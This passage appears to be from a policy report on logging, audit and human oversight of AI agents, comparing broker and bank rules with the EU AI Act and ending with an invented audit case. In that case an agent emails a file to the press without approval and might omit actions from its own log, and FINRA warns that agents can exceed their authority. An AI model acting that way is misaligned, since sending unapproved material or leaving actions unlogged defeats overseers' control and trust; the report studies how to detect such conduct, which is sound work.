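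Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that particular weakness without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He should have certified that its controls did comply, but he had not noticed the difference, and a supporting report signed by eight senior employees contained a similar mistake. All nine believed what they were signing, so AI executives asked to certify their logs and tests could also sign faulty certificates in good faith.

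Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That is under 3 percent of what the fault had cost. Knight also had to hire and pay an independent consultant to review its software and controls. It could choose the consultant, but the SEC's staff could object, and the consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. This arrangement gives a company less control than it has over an ordinary audit, but far more than factories had in the Gujarat experiment.

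### What American brokers must record

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form the broker must keep them. For each customer order, the broker must record the terms, the account, the times it received and entered the order, the price and, where feasible, the time of execution. The record must also name the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who took the order. The broker must keep this record for at least three years, and some others, such as the daily ledger of trades, for at least six.

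From 1997, brokers could store these records electronically only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Many complained that they kept these archives only to satisfy the rule, separately from the systems they actually used. In 2022 the SEC added the option of ordinary storage, provided the system keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, identifies who made each one, and can re-create the original record. Brokers can choose the technology, such as write-once disks or hash chains, in which each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before.

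Both options protect a log's integrity by preventing entries from being altered or removed undetected once they are written. They do much less to ensure that the log is complete, because storage rules can only protect records that reach the archive. Rule 17a-4 also covers messages about a broker's business, and in December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because employees, including managers, had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm kept no copies of those messages. Penalties against dozens of other firms followed. An AI agent that can choose among several message channels would create the same problem.

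One broker's records cannot show trading across the whole market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. In July 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC told the stock exchanges and FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision, to build a central database of orders in American shares and options, called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers report every step of an order, from receipt through any changes to execution or cancellation, by eight o'clock the next morning. A code links each order to a customer. Staff of the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges can search the database, but investors and the public cannot.

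The system was not completed until 2024. By then it cost about $250 million a year to run, several times what its planners had estimated in 2016. Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let the exchanges and FINRA pass their costs on to brokers. A federal appeals court overturned the plan in July 2025 because the SEC had not justified letting them pass on the entire cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

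The other dispute is over privacy. Critics object to a government database that tracks the trading of millions of people not suspected of wrongdoing, and in 2024 a civil liberties group sued the SEC over it. The SEC had already dropped Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for most individual American investors. Regulators can still use a customer's code to follow that person's orders, and ask the broker for the name when they have a reason. Designers of AI logs could also use codes and store identities separately. This would work less well for an agent's emails, because they are full of names.

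### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

EU rules on algorithmic trading that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade at very high speed to keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years and to give them to the national regulator on request. The firms' clocks must stay within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of standard time so that investigators can tell which of two orders came first. For most other electronic trading, the limit is one millisecond.

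All firms that use trading algorithms must also assess themselves once a year. The firm's risk managers write a report on its algorithms and controls, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. The review includes a stress test at twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. The whole review takes place inside the firm, and Knight's experience suggests that internal reviewers can easily confirm the existing controls and overlook missing ones.

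Two of the other requirements would have been more useful to Knight. A firm needs a "kill function" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. At Knight, positions from several sources ended up in the same account, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever the router had bought before someone used it.

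### What FINRA tells brokers about AI agents

FINRA publishes an annual report on its examiners' findings. The 2026 edition (FINRA, 2025) has a chapter on generative AI (AI that produces text and other content), which includes a page on agents. Brokers were still using generative AI mostly in modest ways, most commonly to summarise documents and extract information from them.

FINRA's rules and the securities laws, including those on record-keeping, communications and fair dealing, bind brokers whatever technology they use. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, and that duty still applies when AI does some of the work.

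All of the more specific guidance is advisory. FINRA states that its report creates no new requirements and that readers should not infer that any of the practices in it are compulsory. It suggests that brokers might store logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the results. For agents, FINRA suggests considering how to monitor the systems and data an agent can reach, where to require human involvement, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. It also warns that an agent may exceed its authority, and that long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace.

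A broker whose agent places an order must still record the order. If the agent writes to a customer about it, the message is presumably a business communication that the broker has to keep. No existing category of record clearly covers the instructions the agent received, the documents it consulted or the options it rejected. The broker could therefore comply fully with its record-keeping duties and still be unable to explain why the agent placed the order.

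### How banks review their models

Banks have a different tradition, built around statistical models such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number.

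Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to keep an inventory of their models, including those under development and those recently retired. People who had not built a model and had no stake in its approval were supposed to validate it. Validation had three parts. In the example of the refused loan, reviewers would check whether the model's design made sense, for instance whether it gave unpaid debts a reasonable weight. They would monitor whether it still performed properly as its data and customers changed. They would also compare its predictions with what happened, by checking how many borrowers in each score band had defaulted.

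The comparison with outcomes can't show whether the model was wrong about the woman the bank refused, because she never got a loan to repay. A model that predicts well on average can still be badly wrong about her because of a stray debt in the data. American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, which might reveal such a mistake, but a model review is not designed to find it.

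The most useful idea in SR 11-7 for AI would be "effective challenge", critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for managers to act on their reports. Many reviews fail because the reviewers lack that standing. At Knight, a senior member of each business unit had to approve the control staff's work on that unit.

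Model reviewers are usually the bank's own employees. Government examiners then assess how well the bank manages its models. Banks fund the OCC through compulsory charges, much as public companies fund the PCAOB, although a national bank that dislikes its supervisor can switch to a state charter. Examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so a refused applicant would not learn that examiners had criticised the model that scored her.

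### AI outside the guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps inventories, validation and effective challenge, but in less firm terms. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they describe an inventory as "common industry practice". Examiners will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

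A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any system the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, so a conventional credit-scoring model should still get a review. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

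Even without the footnote, agents would have fitted awkwardly under the agencies' definition of a model, which is a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates" by applying statistical, economic or financial theories. An agent that answers a customer's complaint or makes a payment produces something else. The definition also leaves out ordinary rule-based software, so Knight's order router would probably not have counted as a model either. Nor does the definition cover what a system has permission to do, although the harm it can cause depends a good deal on that.

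American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must now solve many of the problems of AI themselves, especially those of agents. State attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because the policies could obstruct the oversight that AI-related risks require. The agencies do have a case for waiting, since detailed rules for agents written in 2024, for example, would probably be out of date by now, but that seems a better reason to keep rules general than to have none.

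The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking in particular about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A month later, the law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the request was still only planned and that the answers might inform future supervisory expectations. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the agencies had issued it.

Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, gave them a set of suggested questions, documents and risk levels.

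In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Following a recent executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence". It recommends judging a system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a clear improvement on the definition in SR 26-2, and would have ranked Knight's router among the riskiest systems.

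Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a bank might record about an agent before using it, including the agent's purpose, who or what may call on it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank's inventory may link these limits to a named owner. All of this is optional, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. An examiner can ask for a record of an agent's permissions, but the framework does not require the bank to have one.

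Canada has taken the other course. In September 2025, its federal regulator of banks and insurers published Guideline E-23, which applies from 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative or agentic systems. Institutions of every size should keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk and have people independent of its developers review it, with more effort where the risk is greater. The rating can take a model's autonomy into account. E-23 is also a guideline rather than a detailed legal code for agents, but the regulator has told Canadian banks in advance to list, rate and review AI agents. It is too early to know how good those reviews will be.

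### Extending the rules to AI agents

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent answer customers and make payments on their behalf. Trading rules would be a good model for recording each payment, but they cover little of what led to it. Bank model reviews would examine the system as a whole but wouldn't keep a record of individual decisions. The table shows what a lawmaker could take from each and what would still be missing.

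| Part of the record | What finance already has | What an agent would add |
|---|---|---|
| Action and time | Brokers record each order and its execution. The Consolidated Audit Trail also follows the steps in between. | Emails, payments, changes to files and calls to other software |
| Responsibility | EU firms can trace an order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. | The person who set the task, and any other agent that passed it on |
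| Version | Banks list their models, and FINRA suggests tracking versions. | The model, instructions and connected tools in use for each action |
| Information used | Brokers keep the terms of the customer's order. | Prompts, retrieved documents and replies from other systems |
| Limits | Brokers must set credit or capital limits and block orders that exceed them. | The agent's permissions at the time, and any action that the system blocked |
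| Human involvement | Brokers record who took or entered an order. | Who approved the action, and what that person saw |
| Later changes | Rule 17a-4 requires unalterable storage or a trail of changes. | Almost nothing, apart from far more data to store |

The rule in the last row would be the easiest to adopt because it does not depend on the type of record. The clock accuracy requirement needs some adjustment. An agent that sends emails does not need a clock accurate to 100 microseconds, but if the bank, its software supplier and the payment service keep separate logs, their clocks must agree closely enough for an investigator to put the events in order.

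The largest gap is in recording the information used, because an order to buy 500 shares is complete in itself, whereas an agent's payment may depend on a long conversation and a dozen documents. Keeping all that material would be expensive and would create much worse privacy problems than the Consolidated Audit Trail does. A lawmaker might reasonably require full records only where an agent can spend money or change someone's rights, which is roughly how the OCC ranks risk. Much of the evidence about system versions would also have to come from the supplier, and the agencies acknowledged in SR 26-2 that suppliers may not give banks the code, data or methods behind their products.

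Nobody could read all these entries as they arrive. Knight's router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and a large bank's agents might produce a comparable number of records in a day. Software would have to check the entries first, using checks like the one the SEC suggested for Knight. If a customer asks for one payment and the agent makes forty, software that compares instructions with actions can stop it without any understanding of how the agent reasons. The same check would miss a single payment to the wrong person, so people would have to sample the records for errors of that kind. The bank would also need a kill function that withdraws the agent's access to accounts, since the bank can't recall money that has already left.

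The first human reviewers would probably be the bank's own model-risk staff, who know its systems but depend on it for their careers. Examiners could then choose a sample of log entries and repeat the staff's checks on them. The OCC and its state counterparts already have access to banks' records, while outside auditors of AI systems usually lack such access. It is less certain that these regulators have enough people who can assess an agent. A consultant hired on the terms the SEC set for Knight could fill that gap after a serious failure, but customers would already have lost their money.

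A bad finding would also need consequences, and the brokers' rules are much stronger on this than the banks' guidance. A broker breaks a rule by failing to keep a record of an order, even if the trade was harmless. Being unable to reconstruct what a payment agent did does not violate SR 26-2 or the OCC's framework, so a bank's examiners would have to show that the bank had violated some other law or that its practices were unsafe.

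## The European Union's logging and oversight rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many industries, unlike the rules for brokers and banks. It divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The rules on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, meaning those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit, and those that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

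Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill ten warehouse jobs. Six hundred people apply. The tool ranks one woman 212th, the recruiter reads only the top 40 applications, and the chain rejects her with a standard email. She suspects the tool marked her down for a four-year gap in her employment, when she was raising children.

### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

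The tool is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that they cover CV filtering and candidate evaluation. Involving a person in the decision does not by itself change the classification. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* points out that the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. A tool that scores people on their work history would probably count as profiling.

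These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few weeks before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. No company has yet had to keep a log under these rules, so nobody knows how well they work.

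Many systems will stay exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a company puts a tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties will not apply until the company significantly changes the tool's design. The exemption also covers copies of the same model that the company sells after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but those meant for private employers have no such deadline. Sellers therefore have a reason to release products early and describe later changes as minor, although few AI products go for years without a substantial update.

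### What the tool must record

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
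2. helping the provider to monitor the system after sale;
3. helping the deployer to monitor it in use.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes no format or list of fields for most systems. All three purposes concern how the system behaves as a whole, and none is to let an applicant or a court reconstruct a single decision. The wording supports two readings. The software company could argue that it complies by logging the date, the version, the number of applications and any errors. A strict regulator could reply that Article 12 also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that a tool for ranking people should be traceable to each person's rank.

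Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people from a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must be able to log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. A record of who verified the result would be very useful in hiring, but because lawmakers required it only for biometric systems, it is hard to argue that Article 12 implicitly requires it for other systems.

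Companies may well leave the identity of the person overseeing a result out of their logs. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed an open-source tracing tool partly to meet Article 12. The tool let developers follow inputs, outputs and errors through the system, but the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who had overseen the result. Recording that person's identity would have required rebuilding parts of the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

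Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer. Each is responsible only for logs "under their control". If the tool runs on the software company's servers, the supermarket may control no logs and will depend on its contract to see any. Unlike the American rule for brokers, the articles on logs don't require unalterable storage or a trail of every change.

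### What the recruiter and the supermarket must do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, among other things, to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

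The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the supermarket's own duties. The supermarket must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and tell applicants that it is using one. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Having to stop is a serious consequence, but it depends on the supermarket noticing the problem and being willing to report it.

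The recruiter in the example had the power to override the woman's rank but never saw her application. It is unclear whether that counts as effective oversight, because the Act does not specify how many applications an overseer should read or require a record that the overseer read any. Remote biometric identification is again the exception, since two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can drop the second check for police, migration and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

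Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the person likely to over-rely on the system works for the deployer, which sets the time pressure. An on-screen warning would do little to help a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 600 applications, and experience with reviewers at health insurers gives further reason to doubt such warnings.

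### What the applicant can find out

Article 86 lets the woman ask the supermarket for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not give her access to the log. The supermarket might truthfully answer that the tool scored applicants on experience and reliability and that her score was too low, without mentioning the employment gap.

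BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that test, the supermarket would have to mention the gap. But researchers at AlgoSoc expect Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a similar one.

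The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A ranking that leaves 560 applications unread looks rather similar, so the GDPR may give the woman a better claim.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendment did not change that date. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and older systems are exempt from almost all of the Act. An employer who received a request under Article 86 today could plausibly argue that the right does not yet cover its tool.

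### When authorities can read the logs

The market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, are the main public bodies that read the logs. A provider must give them the logs under its control if they make a reasoned request. Deployers have only a general duty to cooperate under the Act, but the authorities can also use their ordinary powers to demand documents. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces discrimination law can obtain records through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for them if necessary. The public body also keeps any power it already had to approach the company directly.

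The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the software company if it also developed the general-purpose model on which the tool runs, or belongs to the same group as the developer. The supermarket stays under national supervision. The amendment lets the AI Office order a company to preserve data, inspect its premises and appoint independent outside auditors. The AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. As in the Gujarat experiment, the company does not choose the auditor, but the AI Office has no duty to carry out audits on a schedule.

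Breaches of most provider and deployer duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. Authorities can also order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. None of these rules obliges the supermarket to reconsider the woman's application, so she would need to rely on discrimination law for that.

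### Who checks the tool before it goes on sale

Before selling the tool, the software company must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, including hiring, credit and education, the company does this itself, and no outsider has to review the assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The company verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that it developed the tool as the documentation describes.

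Biometric systems are the exception among the listed uses, because their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied approved standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a government to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider may usually choose any notified body, so the provider keeps some of the influence that Enron had over its auditor, Andersen. For police, immigration and asylum systems, a public authority does this assessment instead.

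The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. Governments cannot currently designate any notified bodies for hiring tools. The amendment lists the types of system for which they may do so, and biometrics is the only one of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses that it includes. By contrast, the largest online platforms must already pay for a yearly outside audit under the Digital Services Act.

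Under the Act, hiring tools will remain subject to self-assessment even after standards exist, unless the Commission acts. The current lack of standards is a reason to delay outside checks, because an outside assessor would have little to measure a tool against, but that reason will no longer apply once the standards exist.

### The unfinished logging standards

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Because Article 12 leaves so much open, the standard may in practice determine what goes into a log.

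Two standards are meant to do this: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and EN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical detail, while the European text links it to the Act and creates the presumption. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, and EN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the international text a 2026 edition number but still lists the European version as a final draft.

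*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the drafts as they stood that December. Systems would log events during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The entries would include error codes, the severity of a failure, retry attempts, and whether the system passed the problem to a person. They would also include time stamps and, "where privacy permits", user identities. Companies would have to decide who can read, write or delete logs, but could choose their own format.

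Much of this is useful to engineers looking for a malfunction but less useful to the rejected applicant, because a tool can unfairly rank her 212th without producing an error code. Logs of human interventions would not help her either, because her recruiter did not intervene.

Until the standards are ready, companies have to rely on informal help. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to record-keeping for this period, but it is not legally binding.

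### The case for recording how people and AI work together

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the usual logs are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Companies typically record inputs, outputs, time stamps, software calls, versions and errors. But according to the paper, many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was responsible for what, or because nobody exercised oversight. Each step can look normal in the log even when the process as a whole has gone wrong. The supermarket's log, for example, would show that the tool ranked 600 applications without a fault and that a recruiter invited ten people.

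The paper proposes a minimum record with six kinds of entry. The table applies them to the supermarket.

| Proposed entry | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The recruiter let the tool decide which applications anyone would read. |
| Declared and observed role | The supermarket describes the tool as advisory, but nobody below 40th place had a chance. |
| Oversight checkpoints | The recruiter opened 40 applications and changed no rankings. |
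| Repair episodes | A colleague noticed that the tool misread foreign diplomas and corrected three scores. |
| Grounding signals | Nothing indicates that the recruiter knew the "reliability" score counted employment gaps. |
| Ownership of the final decision | A named manager approved the rejections. |

An investigator could use this record to see within minutes that the tool had in effect rejected 560 people. An ordinary log might also show this, but only if it recorded which applications the recruiter opened.

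The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. It illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The case is a good example of confused responsibility, but the customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and won without any special log.

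The proposal is also a debatable reading of the law, because Article 12 requires the names of human checkers only for biometric systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but that a company will struggle to demonstrate compliance with Article 14 if its records cannot show that effective oversight was possible. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise treats logging and oversight as separate duties. This approach seems the better legal basis for most of what the conference paper proposes.

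The scheme also has practical difficulties. Software can record which files a recruiter opened, but someone has to enter who is responsible for the final decision, and people may fill in that field without thinking. Unions might object to the detailed record the scheme would create of how employees work, and the Act lets member states set stricter worker protections than its own.

### Six months, discrimination claims and privacy law

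The log can help the woman only if it still exists when she needs it. EU law lets member states set their own time limits for discrimination claims, and these limits vary widely. German law has long given rejected applicants two months from the rejection to make a written claim and then three more months to sue. In Ireland the limit is six months, which can be extended to twelve for good reason. French law allows five years from the time the discrimination comes to light.

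Suppose the tool ranks her on 1 March and the supermarket rejects her on 1 May. The Act does not specify when the six months start. If they run from the ranking, the supermarket may delete the log on 1 September. In Germany she would have to make her written claim by 1 July, so the supermarket would know about the dispute while it still had the log. In Ireland she could wait until the end of October without an extension, and the log might be gone by then. In France she could still have a valid claim years after the log needed to check it was deleted.

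Discrimination may also become visible only after several rounds of hiring. The Act's time periods are poorly matched too. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, and the AI Office has five years to impose a fine. An investigator who arrives in the third year could therefore read how the provider designed the tool but might find no record of how it affected any applicant.

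Under the GDPR, organisations may collect only the personal data they need and must not keep it for longer than their purpose requires. The AI Act leaves those rules in place, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Job applicants have an interest in deletion, because an employer might consult a log of their scores and supposed weaknesses if they applied again.

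The GDPR partly eases the conflict by allowing organisations to keep data they need to bring or defend legal claims. A French employer could probably justify keeping a restricted log for much longer than six months, but the AI Act does not require it to. Keeping the data exposes the employer to complaints and possible fines under privacy law, whereas deleting it after six months usually satisfies the AI Act and removes evidence that might be used against the employer.

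A 2012 Court of Justice ruling does, however, give cautious employers some reason to keep records. The Court held that a rejected job applicant had no general right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that a court could count a complete refusal of information against the employer. An employer with no log might therefore find it harder to defend itself. It is unclear whether a court would draw the same conclusion from a routine deletion that the AI Act allowed.

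Lawmakers could remove most of the uncertainty by tying the minimum period for keeping logs to the national time limit for claims, and by requiring employers to preserve the relevant entries once a dispute begins. Employers could protect applicants' privacy by replacing names with codes, as in America's Consolidated Audit Trail, although a detailed work history can still identify someone.

Bias is harder to audit, because whoever checks for it has to know which applicants belong to an ethnic or religious group to tell whether the tool disadvantages that group. The amended Act lets companies use this sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but they must not share it with other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An outside auditor who doubted the company's results would have to collect the data again,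 probably by asking the applicants.

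## What a decision log must contain: checking whether a person approved an agent's emails

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs but does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, takes a typical statement about an AI agent and works out which records could show whether it is true. Zhao invented the firm in the example and its records for teaching, and no real agent was involved.

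The firm uses an agent to summarise the documents in a case folder and email them to an outside lawyer. According to the firm, "a person approves every external email". But the agent emailed a document to a press address on 6 March 2026. Its log contains a confirmation that the agent collected in its chat window from the account of an employee called Alvarez. An auditor wants to know whether the firm's statement is true.

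### Rewriting the statement

The statement sounds precise, but it leaves a lot open. It is unclear whether a click in a chat window counts as approval, whether a person may approve ten documents at once, and which months "every" covers. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies four things:

1. The policy and its version. Version 3 of the firm's policy P-7 requires each external email with an attachment to fall within a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the permission before the email goes out, but may approve several documents for one recipient together.
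2. The actions and the period. The claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address from 1 to 31 March 2026.
3. The records and their writers. The agent writes its own log. The firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions (called grants), logs each grant and who approved it. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery.
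4. The decision rule, which fixes in advance what evidence leads to which verdict.

Under Zhao's rule, the claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one email in scope broke the policy. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope, and every one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

The idea of agreeing on the rule first comes from professional auditing, where auditors must ask, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails that check. Agreeing first also stops the firm or its critics from redefining "approves" after seeing the logs.

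The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It covers only emails with attachments, although an agent can also disclose plenty in the body of a message, and it allows a person to approve emails in batches. A client who read the firm's statement would probably not have guessed either limit, so publishing the rewritten version would have some value even if no auditor ever tested it.

### Five states of evidence

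Zhao then varies the evidence that the auditor receives.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step but let the agent email any address. The auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because the settings don't record what the agent did. The auditor can still see that the agent has more access than it needs, since an agent that writes to one lawyer doesn't need to be able to email the press.

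State B concerns email tx-19, sent on 4 March. The authorization server recorded Alvarez's approval of a grant at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. All three records contain the same recipient and the same hash of the attachment, a short code that changes if the file changes. This email complied with P-7, but the claim about March remains unverified until someone has matched every other delivery to a grant.

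State C is the email to the press, tx-23. The gateway delivered it and the agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server has no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one, the email broke P-7 and the claim is contradicted, however carefully the firm handled the rest of the month. This verdict concerns only the policy, so Alvarez may still have meant to send the email.

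In state D, the agent's entry for another email, tx-31, names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving it to new storage. The missing log might have contained a valid grant, so this email is undecidable.

In state E, the agent's log passes every test for tampering but contains three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log contains four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the agent's log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. This email is also undecidable until other evidence, such as a gateway record of the sending program, shows who sent it.

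States C and D together show that a firm expecting a bad verdict gains by losing records, unless the loss has consequences of its own. If the firm had also lost the server's log for 6 March, the email to the press would have been undecidable instead of a violation. The rules for American brokers avoid this incentive by treating a missing record as a violation in itself. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure and leaves open whether the absence of a record should ever count against the firm.

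Preventing unapproved emails may be better than detecting them afterward. *Agentic process evidence*, which covers agents that write software, proposes a gate that blocks the release of any change whose record is missing. Zhao similarly suggests that the firm's gateway check for a grant before delivering an email, which would have stopped tx-23.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

An auditor can check a company's accounts against its bank's records, but an agent's log is often the only record of each action, and the agent writes it. Zhao proves that in such cases nobody can show that a claim like the firm's is true.

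The proof compares two possible versions of March. In the first, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, so anyone who reads only the log must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". The gateway's log would differ between the two versions because *c* had to pass through the gateway.

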